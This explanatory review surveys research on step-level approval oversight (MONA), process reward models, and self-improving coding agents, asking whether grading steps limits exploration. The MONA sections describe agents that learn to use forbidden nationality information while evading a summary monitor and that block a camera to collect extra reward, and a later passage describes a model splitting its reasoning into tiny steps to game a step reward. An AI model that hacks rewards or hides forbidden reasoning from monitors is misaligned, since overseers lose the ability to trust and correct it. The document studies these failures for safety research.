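The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. An agent that relied on cash flow would therefore average

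$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.4.$$

In five runs, the MONA agent scored about 0.4, roughly the best possible score without using nationality. The ordinary agent scored close to 1, even though its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but barely changed the MONA agent's, so the ordinary agent was using the forbidden information despite the monitor.

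If agents shouldn't use nationality, MONA gave up no legitimate reward. Measured by reward alone, it lost about 0.6 points out of a possible 1. The size of this loss depends on the researchers' choice to have cash flow predict 70% of decisions. If it had predicted 90%, an agent without access to nationality could have reached 0.8. The experiment confirms that MONA gives up what an agent could earn from a multi-step strategy that the overseer's scores don't favor, but it can't show how large that loss usually is.

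The monitor's scores made little difference here. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of these scores, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, but the agent given ordinary training still behaved in much the same way. The two methods produced different agents because only ordinary training let the reward for the decision shape how the agent wrote the summary.

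Rewarding a long-term strategy doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn it, even if the agent finds it during training. Farquhar and colleagues also tested two agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to cooperate, so that whichever valued an item more would get it for almost nothing. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, and their rewards rose when they did. But they always went back to plain competitive bidding, which was also the strategy they learned under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the learning setup and left the task out of their main results.

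### Blocking the camera

The language-model experiments had only two steps per task, so they couldn't test horizons between one step and the whole task. To test those, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole, and a camera that watches the hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, or after 50 moves. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both boxes into the hole and earning points for each.

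To simulate an overseer, the researchers calculated the best way to do the task as intended. They based the approval for each move on how much reward this intended behaviour would go on to earn. They could make the overseer worse by adding random noise to the approval values. They also varied the optimisation horizon from 1 step, which is MONA, to all 50 steps, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

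With perfect approval, the agent did the job properly at a horizon of 1 and became more likely to cheat as the horizon grew. When approval was noisy, it failed more often at a horizon of 1 and needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed strongly without cheating at some intermediate horizon.

With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it avoided cheating better than it did with very noisy approval. The noise in that comparison had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost the value of a box. Errors that large can presumably make a step towards cheating look attractive.

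The intermediate horizon works because cheating takes more moves than doing the job. On a larger grid, both took more moves and the overall pattern stayed the same. When the researchers changed the task so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe. In practice nobody knows how many steps the shortest reward hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise estimating it cautiously.

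Productive detours may take longer than such a limit allows. In the wall example, a project that looked worse for 20 steps in a row needed a horizon of 41 steps. If the agent could complete a reward hack in 15 steps, training with a horizon long enough for the project would probably reinforce the hack too.

These results have two weaknesses as evidence about exploration. The noise was as likely to raise a step's score as to lower it, so it represents an unreliable overseer, not one who is biased against unfamiliar steps. The researchers also computed the agent's behaviour with value iteration, which calculates the value of every position directly, so the agent never had to discover anything by trial and error.

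The researchers also trained a neural network by trial and error, ten times with each method. Ordinary training again produced agents that blocked the camera, while MONA with perfect approval produced agents that did the job as intended. They then started MONA training from an agent that already cheated every time. It replaced the cheating with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch needed to learn that behaviour. This was the best of three runs, but the other two looked similar.

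Farquhar and colleagues ran this last test to separate two effects. MONA can steer an agent away from trying a strategy, and it can stop reinforcing a strategy the agent has already tried. The agent in this test was already cheating at the start, so only the change in reinforcement can explain why it stopped. For the critics, this makes the potential loss of capability larger, because MONA would presumably also train away a useful habit the agent already had if its overseer saw no point in it.

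### An overseer that has to learn

Perfect approval in the grid came from a calculation that already contained the right answer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tested overseers that had to learn how to judge moves. Heath trained two simple statistical models on sampled moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to an episode of intended behaviour, and the other did the same for reward hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

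| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath used those data to confirm the contrast but did not repeat the million-step runs.

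Intended behaviour was 88 percentage points lower with a learned overseer than with a perfect one, but the agents with learned overseers trained for only 768 to 3,072 steps. If a step is a single move in the grid, 1,536 steps amount to about 30 full-length attempts at the task, compared with 20,000 in a million-step run. An agent with a perfect overseer might also have done badly after 30 attempts, so the learned overseer may not explain the whole gap.

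The absence of reward hacking is also hard to interpret because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might have taught it to do the job or to block the camera. Heath also notes that most of the results come from single runs, and that the learned overseers may have been too weak to teach the agent any coherent behaviour.

To measure how much an imperfect overseer reduces an agent's performance, researchers would need to compare equally long runs with a learned overseer and a perfect one, long enough for the agent with the perfect overseer to succeed. The difference would reflect the learned overseer's poor judgement in general. To find out how much of it came from rejected detours, researchers would also have to check which steps the learned overseer scored too low.

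### Strategies the overseer doesn't understand

Farquhar and colleagues designed their tasks to make reward hacking easy to see. In each one, the multi-step strategy that agents learned under ordinary training but not under MONA was a form of cheating. None of the tasks contained a valuable strategy that the overseer failed to understand, so they didn't test whether MONA would miss one.

Suppose instead that the owner wants both boxes in the hole, and the camera is a faulty sensor that ends the job too early. The overseer hasn't thought of covering the camera and expects one box per episode. The rewards and approval scores stay the same, so training would produce the same agents. Going by the figures in the table, the ordinary agent would deliver both boxes about nine times out of ten, while the MONA agent would reliably deliver one. Blocking the camera would now be a productive detour, and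 the owner would lose nearly half the deliveries by using MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has this drawback. They say an agent trained this way would struggle to learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, and might never learn it, because the move surprised human experts. The experts understood it only after the game, which is too late for approval. An agent can try to explain an unfamiliar strategy in advance, which is one reason Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent could still outperform people. Nobody knows whether an explanation of Move 37 would have convinced an expert at the time.

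In the discussion below the post, a reader asked whether step-by-step approval would produce agents that impress their overseers but get nothing done. One of the researchers gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu link, but would then see the menu page and approve going back. The agent might be somewhat inefficient, but it could still book the table.

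This defence works for steps the overseer wrongly approves, because the mistake is visible on the next page. It works less well for steps the overseer wrongly rejects, because the agent becomes less likely to take them and the overseer gets fewer chances to see where they lead.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time. They thought reward hacking was still doing limited harm, and they expected MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. They intended it for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and said its effect on performance needed more empirical work. Early in the project they had tried some more realistic tasks, but they found multi-step reinforcement learning on language models too hard to get working, even without MONA. They thought this had probably become easier since then, but the core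 team had moved on to other projects.

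## Does grading each reasoning step make language models explore less?

In the experiments published so far, grading each reasoning step usually doesn't make language models explore less. When researchers add step scores to the training of reasoning models, accuracy usually rises, and in several cases the models also keep a wider range of solutions than models trained on final answers alone. But under a common labelling rule, a model that catches its own mistake gets no credit, and one penalty on backtracking seems to have made a model lose some of its rarer solutions. Almost all of this work uses problems with known answers and rewards the final answer along with the steps, so it tests approval-based oversight only indirectly.

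Whether grading each step discourages exploration depends a lot on what the score measures. In the lidar project, the month spent on the noisy light detector would pass if graded on correctness but score low if graded on apparent progress. Some methods also score brevity, which would lower the score for the extra month regardless of what it produced.

Only graders that score progress or brevity penalise a detour whose steps are all correct. Approval is a kind of progress score, but most step graders that researchers have built for mathematics are meant to score correctness.

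### How researchers build a step grader

A process reward model is a language model that scores the steps of another model's reasoning. To build one, researchers collect solutions, split them into steps and label each step right or wrong. They then train a model to predict each label from the problem and the steps up to that point.

The finished grader has three uses. It can pick the best of several complete solutions, which researchers call best-of-N. It can guide a search, in which the solver generates, say, eight possible next steps and continues from the one with the highest score. Its scores can also serve as rewards for training the solver. Only training changes the solver. A grader that gives detours low scores will reject good solutions in the first two uses, but the solver will keep generating them.

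Labels from people are expensive, so many researchers use Monte Carlo estimation. They take a partial solution, let a model finish it $K$ times, and label the latest step with

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the right answer}}{K}.$$

A cruder version labels the step right if any continuation succeeds. Either way, the label measures how well a particular model would do from that point on, much like approval based on an expert's future reward. But the label comes from actual results, which MONA's overseer is not allowed to use.

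These labels are quite unreliable. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the cruder version agreed with people's labels on only 61 to 67% of steps. A wrong step can pass because the continuing model corrects the mistake, and a correct step can fail because the model isn't good enough to finish the problem. Critics of approval worry about correct steps failing, which should happen most often on hard problems.

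The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models label the same 1,000 solutions. The labels matched on 79% of the steps, and matched less often on longer solutions. Labelling about a million steps with eight continuations each took roughly 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

### Credit for catching a mistake

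Many training sets for step graders still label every step after the first error as wrong, as Uesato and colleagues did, or leave those steps out. This made sense when language models wrote short solutions and rarely revisited earlier steps, but reasoning models often make an error, detect it, and try another approach.

Suppose a model has to find the area of a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 6, and starts by wrongly assuming a right angle.

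| Step | First-error rule | Yang and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The two equal sides meet at a right angle | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2. So the area is 5 × 5 / 2 = 12.5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3. But 25 + 25 is not 36, so there is no right angle | Wrong | Right |
| 4. The height over the long side is 4 | Wrong | Right |
| 5. So the area is 6 × 4 / 2 = 12 | Wrong | Right |

Yang and colleagues replace the first-error rule with two others. Under error propagation, a step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, as step 2 does. Under error cessation, a step counts as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach, as step 3 does.

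They first measured how often existing graders accept solutions with correct final answers, some flawless and some containing a mistake that the model later fixed. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the flawless solutions as correct and 88% of the repaired ones. A grader from the Skywork series accepted 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd's grader accepted 79% and 27%.

Yang and colleagues then had a language model label steps by the new rules and trained their own grader on those labels. When this grader picked one of 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, its pick was correct 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best older grader. When it guided the search step by step, the gain was only one percentage point. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems, it tied with the best older grader at picking finished solutions, and using it to guide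 the search led to one more solved problem than using any older grader.

The graders in that comparison learned from different data, so the labelling rules may not explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues also trained two graders on the same solutions, one with their labels and one with Monte Carlo labels. Given 64 solutions per problem, the grader trained on their labels picked a correct one for 78.6% of problems, and the grader trained on Monte Carlo labels did so for 76.0%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling rule either, because their labels also used a language model's judgement instead of Monte Carlo estimation. None of these experiments used the grader to train a solver.

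If someone did train a solver on first-error labels alone, it would get no credit for recovering from a mistake. Steps 3 to 5 in the table score the same as three more steps based on the false right angle. A reward for the final answer would restore the incentive to recover, because only the solver that checks its work gets 12. First-error labels would also make the solver less likely to try an approach it wasn't sure of, since one false assumption loses the credit for every later step.

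The first-error rule is still in use. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, define a partial solution as wrong if it contains any error, so every continuation of a faulty step also counts as wrong. They describe finding the first error as a widely adopted criterion for judging graders, and use a variant of their method for solutions with self-correction.

Xie and colleagues deal with recoveries by labelling false starts more strictly. A language model checks whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrected the one being labelled. If so, the continuation no longer counts in that step's favour. In the triangle example, step 1 loses any credit it had received because a later step fixed the mistake. They then train a grader on the cleaned labels, replace any label that differs strongly from the grader's score with that score, and train again.

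When a grader trained on the raw labels picked one of eight solutions, it was right 71.5% of the time, which is worse than the 72.7% the solver achieved with a single attempt. Training the grader on the cleaned and revised labels raised the grader's accuracy to 75.9%. Choosing the most common answer among the eight, without a grader, gave 75.8%.

This method is stricter about false starts but doesn't penalise sound detours, because only wrong steps lose credit. It could still discourage a solver that learns by trying things, because a wrong guess is sometimes the easiest way to find out what is wrong with an idea, and Xie and colleagues give no credit for that.

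### Penalising slow progress and backtracking

Some methods do penalise steps that are perfectly correct, because reasoning models tend to write far more than they need. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score progress and brevity together in a method called SWAP. They cut a solution into pieces of about 350 tokens, which are words or parts of words. After each piece they measure $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the correct answer. The closer this number is to zero, the more confident the model is. The progress score for step $k$ is

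$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right),$$

so a step earns credit only if it makes the model more confident in the right answer than it has been at any earlier point.

Suppose confidence starts at −3, falls to −3.5 during a detour, and then rises to −1. The detour scores 0 and the next step scores 2. A single direct step from −3 to −1 would also have scored 2. The progress scores always add up to the highest confidence reached minus the starting confidence, so by themselves they don't penalize a detour. Potential-based shaping has a similar property.

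Two further parts of the method can discourage detours. If a correct solution is longer than is typical for that problem, SWAP penalises it in proportion to the excess length and divides the penalty among its steps, with the largest shares going to steps that made the model less confident. It then compares each step's score with the average for steps in correct solutions, so a step that contributes nothing counts against the solution. But unlike in myopic optimisation, each step also receives credit for all the steps after it, so a detour can still earn a net reward if it leads to a large gain.

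Li and colleagues tried several versions on a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of the five tests they used, the 2025 AIME was the hardest for the untrained model.

| Training | Average accuracy on five tests | AIME 2025 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.7% | 23.5% | 9,775 |
| Final answer and overall length | 48.6% | 21.8% | 4,251 |
| Final answer and progress | 52.5% | 24.3% | 5,726 |
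| The same, with a length penalty spread evenly over the steps | 53.4% | 25.4% | 4,676 |
| The same, with the penalty concentrated on low-progress steps (SWAP) | 53.4% | 23.3% | 3,486 |
| Step scores without the final answer | 45.4% | 20.8% | 4,004 |

SWAP made the model more accurate on average while shortening its reasoning by almost two thirds. On a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8% and reasoning length fell by half. Most of the reasoning that the penalty removed was evidently not needed to reach correct answers.

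In the AIME column, however, concentrating the penalty on low-progress steps scored 2.1 points lower than spreading it evenly. It scored one point higher on the 2024 AIME, so the difference may be chance. The penalty's strength had a clearer effect. When Li and colleagues gave the step scores more than about 0.4 times the weight of the final answer, accuracy fell sharply on both AIME tests and less on the easier tests. Hard problems seem to need more of the steps that look unproductive, as the critics would expect.

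*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) penalises backtracking directly. The method has two stages. In the first, problems that the model usually gets wrong come with a series of sub-questions, and the model earns credit for each one it answers correctly before its first mistake. The second stage adds the penalty, but only for solutions with the right final answer. A language model sorts the steps in these solutions into five categories: useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error. A reversion is an unnecessary retreat from reasoning that was already correct, so noticing the false right angle in the triangle problem would not count as one.

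The reward for a correct solution with $N$ steps is the share of useful steps, multiplied by

$$\prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\ln(N+1)},$$

where $r_k$ is the share of steps in each undesirable category and $\lambda_k$ is the penalty for it: 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversions and 0.40 for errors.

A solution with six useful steps, two mechanical ones and two reversions receives a reward of about 0.26. Without the reversions, it would receive about 0.35. The explicit penalty for reversions accounts for only 5% of the reward. Most of the loss arises because the reversions lower the share of useful steps from six in eight to six in ten. So the method discourages any step the judge doesn't consider useful, including a sound experiment that led nowhere, if the judge puts it in another category.

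Accuracy rose with SCOPE-RL too, but mostly in the first stage, before the penalty applied. On one set of training problems, a model trained on final answers alone averaged 55.8% over four tests, compared with 65.9% after SCOPE-RL's first stage and 66.4% after its second. The model also used 16% fewer tokens after the second stage than after the first. On another set of training problems, the three averages were 53.6%, 62.4% and 64.8%.

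After the penalty stage, the model did worse when it had many attempts at each problem. On the first 2025 AIME paper, the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 tries fell from 93.3% after the first stage to 80.0% after the penalty stage. The share fell from 93.3% to 86.7% on the second paper and stayed at 90% on the 2024 competition. Each 2025 paper has only 15 problems, so the model solved two fewer problems on the first and one fewer on the second. Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to reduced diversity, and recommend the model from the first stage to anyone who plans to sample many solutions.

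That is the most direct evidence in these experiments that penalising detours narrows what a model can find, but it is slight. The model trained on final answers alone solved only 86.7% of the problems in each 2025 paper.

### Which kind of training loses variety?

Researchers use two main measures of exploration in language models. One is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

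$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is zero if the model always writes the same thing. The other is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ sampled solutions are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For a problem the model solved once in 256 attempts, pass@1 is 0.4% and pass@128 is 50%. A model that stops using a rare but successful approach therefore loses much more on pass@128 than on pass@1. Neither entropy nor pass@k counts productive detours, since entropy can rise because a model rambles and pass@k can rise because it makes more lucky guesses.

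By both measures, training on final answers alone can reduce exploration. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that analyse data by writing and running code. Such an agent often has to find a column's name by guessing, getting an error message, and then looking at the file. Qiu and colleagues gave existing step graders such errors from runs that ended with the right answer, and the graders often scored them as though the errors had ruined the analysis.

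This made the graders less accurate at choosing between solutions than simply taking the most common answer. On a test called DABStep, the most common of 16 answers was right 38.0% of the time, while the answer chosen by the largest existing grader, with 72 billion parameters, was right 29.1% of the time. That grader did worse with 16 candidates than with eight because it had more chances to choose a bad solution without visible errors.

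Qiu and colleagues built a grader, DataPRM, which can run code to check a step. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0 to a mistake that ruins the analysis, and 0.5 to a mistake the agent can learn from and correct. DataPRM chose the right answer 40.9% of the time. A version without the 0.5 score did so 39.8% of the time, so most of DataPRM's advantage over the older graders came from other features, probably in part from running code.

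They then used DataPRM to train an agent with 7 billion parameters. Half the reward came from the final answer and half from the average step score. In an analysis of ten steps, a failed guess at a column name would lower the total reward by 0.025, while a correct final answer would add at least 0.5. The agent could therefore make many failed guesses and still earn more reward overall if they helped it reach the correct answer.

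After 200 training steps, the entropy of an agent trained on final answers alone had fallen to about 0.12 and its reward had stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. If every choice were between two tokens, these entropies would mean picking the less likely one about 2.6% and 4.4% of the time. Pass@3 improved only with step scores, and the agent trained with them was also more accurate on both final tests. Grading the steps seems to have preserved useful exploration. But DataPRM's score for a step takes into account what the code printed, whereas approval is given before there are any results.

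*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a solution begins well and then goes wrong, an outcome reward discourages the good beginning along with the mistake. Of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the solution.

They also looked for failed solutions that had started correctly. For eight of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded when it continued from the correct part of one of them. The comparison somewhat favors the continuations, because 32 continuations from each of up to 32 beginnings could give the model up to 1,024 more attempts per problem.

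Their method, VPPO, gives a reward of 1 to any solution with a right final answer. It uses a grader only when the final answer is wrong, to find the first error, and then gives 0.5 to most of the correct part before the error and nothing to the rest. The first-error rule does little harm here, because a model that makes a mistake but recovers and reaches the right answer gets full credit. The model can also learn from the correct parts of its solutions when every attempt fails. In a simplified model in which correct paths are rare, Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of steps when learning from final answers, but only roughly in proportion to the number of steps with VPPO.

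| Model | Reward | Average accuracy on eight tests | Pass@128 on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Final answer only | 33.7% | 49.9% |
| | VPPO | 35.4% | 53.4% |
| | Final answer mixed with average step score | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Final answer only | 36.6% | 53.3% |
| | VPPO | 38.0% | 59.9% |
| | Final answer mixed with average step score | 35.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Final answer only | 42.9% | 68.1% |
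| | VPPO | 44.8% | 70.6% |
| | Final answer mixed with average step score | 39.8% | 65.3% |

VPPO improved accuracy and pass@128 on all three models. Mixing the average step score into the reward lowered accuracy on all three and pass@128 on two. So step grading can make a model worse, even when the final answer still counts. The table doesn't show whether discouraged exploration was the reason. The grader was supposed to score correctness, and its mistakes alone could have caused the declines.

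DataPRM also combined an average step score with a score for the final answer, using almost the same formula, and accuracy improved. Its grader penalised correctable mistakes less and could run code to check its judgements, but the tasks and models were different too. Nobody has compared the two graders with everything else kept the same.

VPPO also had a problem with reward hacking. An early version rewarded all the text before the first error, and the model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps because this put more of the text before that error. Leaving the last stretch before the error unrewarded mostly stopped this.

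Outcome rewards can fail even more completely when success is rare. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) gave three small models chains of equations to solve. Half the problems lacked a necessary equation, so their correct answer was "Unknown". After training on final answers alone, all three models scored 100% on the unanswerable problems and 0% on the rest, as a model would by always answering "Unknown".

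The remedy was to add a correct worked solution to the model's own attempts at each problem. All three models then learned to solve some of the answerable problems, and the best model solved 99% of them. The solutions went through every branch of the problem, including the dead ends, before reaching the answer. Worked examples can therefore help when a model can't succeed by itself, but they demonstrate a solution rather than score the model's own steps.

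### Training without the final answer

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a result in favour of step labels, and in 2025 DeepSeek decided not to use learned step graders. Both groups were working with an earlier generation of models, so neither the result nor the decision settles what a better grader would do now.

In research published in 2026, step scores mostly supplement the reward for the final answer instead of replacing it. The companies that make the strongest models publish little about how they reward them, so outsiders can't tell how much step grading they use. Purely approval-based oversight would remove the final answer from the reward, and few researchers have tried anything close to that.

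In Li and colleagues' experiment with SWAP, training without the reward for the final answer lowered the model's accuracy from 47.7% to 45.4%. This happened even though the step scores were based on the correct answer, which an overseer of new research wouldn't have.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found the opposite with a much smaller model and easier problems. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and varied how much of the reward came from grading the reasoning steps.

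| Share of reward from steps | Share from final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.73% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.10% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.40% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.75% |

Step scores alone gave the highest accuracy, ten points above the final answer alone, but they didn't make the model's solutions more concise. Compared with those of the model trained on final answers, its solutions differed more in length from the reference solutions and were less often logically valid (22% versus 40% on a sample of 45 questions). These validity figures come from the paper's results, although its abstract reports the opposite.

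Palandye and colleagues scored each step by whether its calculation matched one in a reference solution. A correct calculation that wasn't in the reference got no credit, so a sound but unfamiliar route would have scored badly. That did little harm on grade-school problems, most of which take two to five steps and have an obvious route. A research project has no reference solution, so an overseer would have to judge an unfamiliar step some other way.

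## Do agents with more freedom to explore achieve more?

Agents with more freedom to explore sometimes achieve more, depending on the kind of freedom. Coding agents that rewrite their own code improve more when the search can return to versions other than the best so far, as critics of approval-based oversight would expect. But agents given a research question, a large budget and little supervision explored less than they had planned and wrote poor papers. In some recent experiments, an AI judge that read changes before anyone tested them guided the search about as well as test results did.

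### Going back to earlier versions

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that starts with one simple coding agent and has it rewrite itself. The agent consists of a language model and the code around it, such as its tools and instructions. Only the code changes. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Modify it. Another language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, and the parent writes this into a copy of its own code.
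3. Test the new agent on coding tasks.
4. Store it in the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is low.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, which contains issues from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

The first step determines how much the search explores. An agent that solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children gets the weight

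$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n},$$

and its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to this weight. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the search is ten times less likely to build on it. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely. The search favors high scores but never gives up on a low-scoring agent completely.

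Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared this system with three simpler versions.

| Version | Agent it builds on next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No open-ended exploration | The latest one that can still edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement | Any in the archive, but the first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

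The version without open-ended exploration did worst, but it is a poor model of an overseer who rejects detours. It accepted every change that left the agent able to edit code, including changes that lowered the score, so it took detours more readily than the full system. It also had no archive to return to, so it couldn't abandon detours that proved unproductive.

The greedy version is closer to what the critics have in mind, because it builds only on the agent that looks best. It scored 10.3 percentage points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the Polyglot gap is larger than the full system's usual variation between runs.

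Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, yet their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A greedy search would not have built on either ancestor.

Some of the advantage may come from measurement error rather than real detours. If an agent solves 40% of tasks on average, its score on 60 tasks can have a standard error of up to about 6 points. A greedy search can spend many rounds on an agent that was merely lucky and never build on a good agent that scored badly by chance. Spreading the attempts over several agents helps in either case.

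*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method beyond coding. Its agents can also rewrite the part of themselves that decides what to change. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write the reward for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the reward had to make the robot walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

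The table gives the median final score over five runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | First agent | With archive | Without archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) |
| Robot reward | 0.060 | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The contrast in paper review is less dramatic than it looks. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right one. The upper limit of 0.560 without an archive suggests that some of those runs also fixed the format, so the archive may mainly have made success more reliable.

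The version without an archive always built on its latest agent, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so this comparison does not test greedy selection either. Removing the archive may also have taken away useful information, because the part of a hyperagent that writes the changes can normally read earlier agents and their results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found such records useful in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. Before rewriting itself, each of their agents compares several of its own attempts, or compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. With this method, a 35-billion-parameter language model improved from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot.

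An archive doesn't guarantee that a search will move past a decent solution to a better one. In the robot test, a reward for standing tall works fairly well, but a reward that makes the robot jump works better. Hyperagents almost always found the jumping reward. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted to the task by hand often found only the reward for standing tall, although it also had an archive.

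### A good agent can have poor descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested whether an agent's present score predicts how well its descendants will do. They examined the scores that guide two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the second of which always builds on its best version. On SWE-bench and Polyglot, the correlations between these scores and the descendants' later success ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores accounted for between 7% and 19% of the variation in that success.

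This is good evidence for the critics' premise that apparent progress can be a poor guide to later progress. But the correlations are positive, so high-scoring agents tended to have better descendants. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, by contrast, scoring robots by distance from the goal worked no better than scoring them at random.

Wang and colleagues propose judging an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The ideal measure is

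$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big],$$

where $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves. CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. It is the expected score of the best agent that will ever descend from $a$, counting $a$ itself. It plays much the same role as the true value $Q^*$ in the condition for approval, while the agent's present score plays the role of the overseer's estimate.

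Nobody can know this value during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade so far. Suppose agent A passes 10 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 8 and 6 of 20. Agent B passes only 8 of 20, but its children pass 12 and 14. A's own score is higher, at 50% to B's 40%. But A's clade passed 24 of 60 tests (40%) and B's passed 34 of 60 (57%), so B has the higher estimate.

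To choose a parent, the program draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on its clade's passes and failures, then builds on the agent with the highest number. When a clade has had few tests, the draws vary widely, so the program sometimes builds on agents with little test data. The pooled estimate had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with later success.

The best agent from this search solved 56.7% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, while the best agents from the two earlier systems solved 53.3% and 50.0%. If the set had 60 tasks, as these percentages suggest, the differences are two and four tasks. The search also used less than half the computing time. So in this experiment, a much better guide to an agent's potential saved a lot of computing time but raised the final score only slightly.

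An overseer deciding whether to approve a step can't use the clade measure, because it depends on what happens after the step. The measure also doesn't help with a new agent, whose clade contains only its own results until it has descendants, and nothing before its first test. The search can discover that an unpromising agent is a stepping stone only by building on it.

### Judging a change before anyone tests it

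Several systems from 2026 change who or what scores the agents. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) keeps the clade measure but uses AI evaluators to score the agents' work. In three other papers, a program or a language model judges changes before any test results exist, much as an overseer would when giving approval.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, used a simple statistical formula to predict how well an agent will do after a change. Its inputs are the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the change. In each round the agent proposes eight changes, and the program tests only the one with the highest prediction. The researchers fitted the formula to the measured results of 96 earlier changes, so each prediction depends on past outcomes but not on the outcome of the proposed change.

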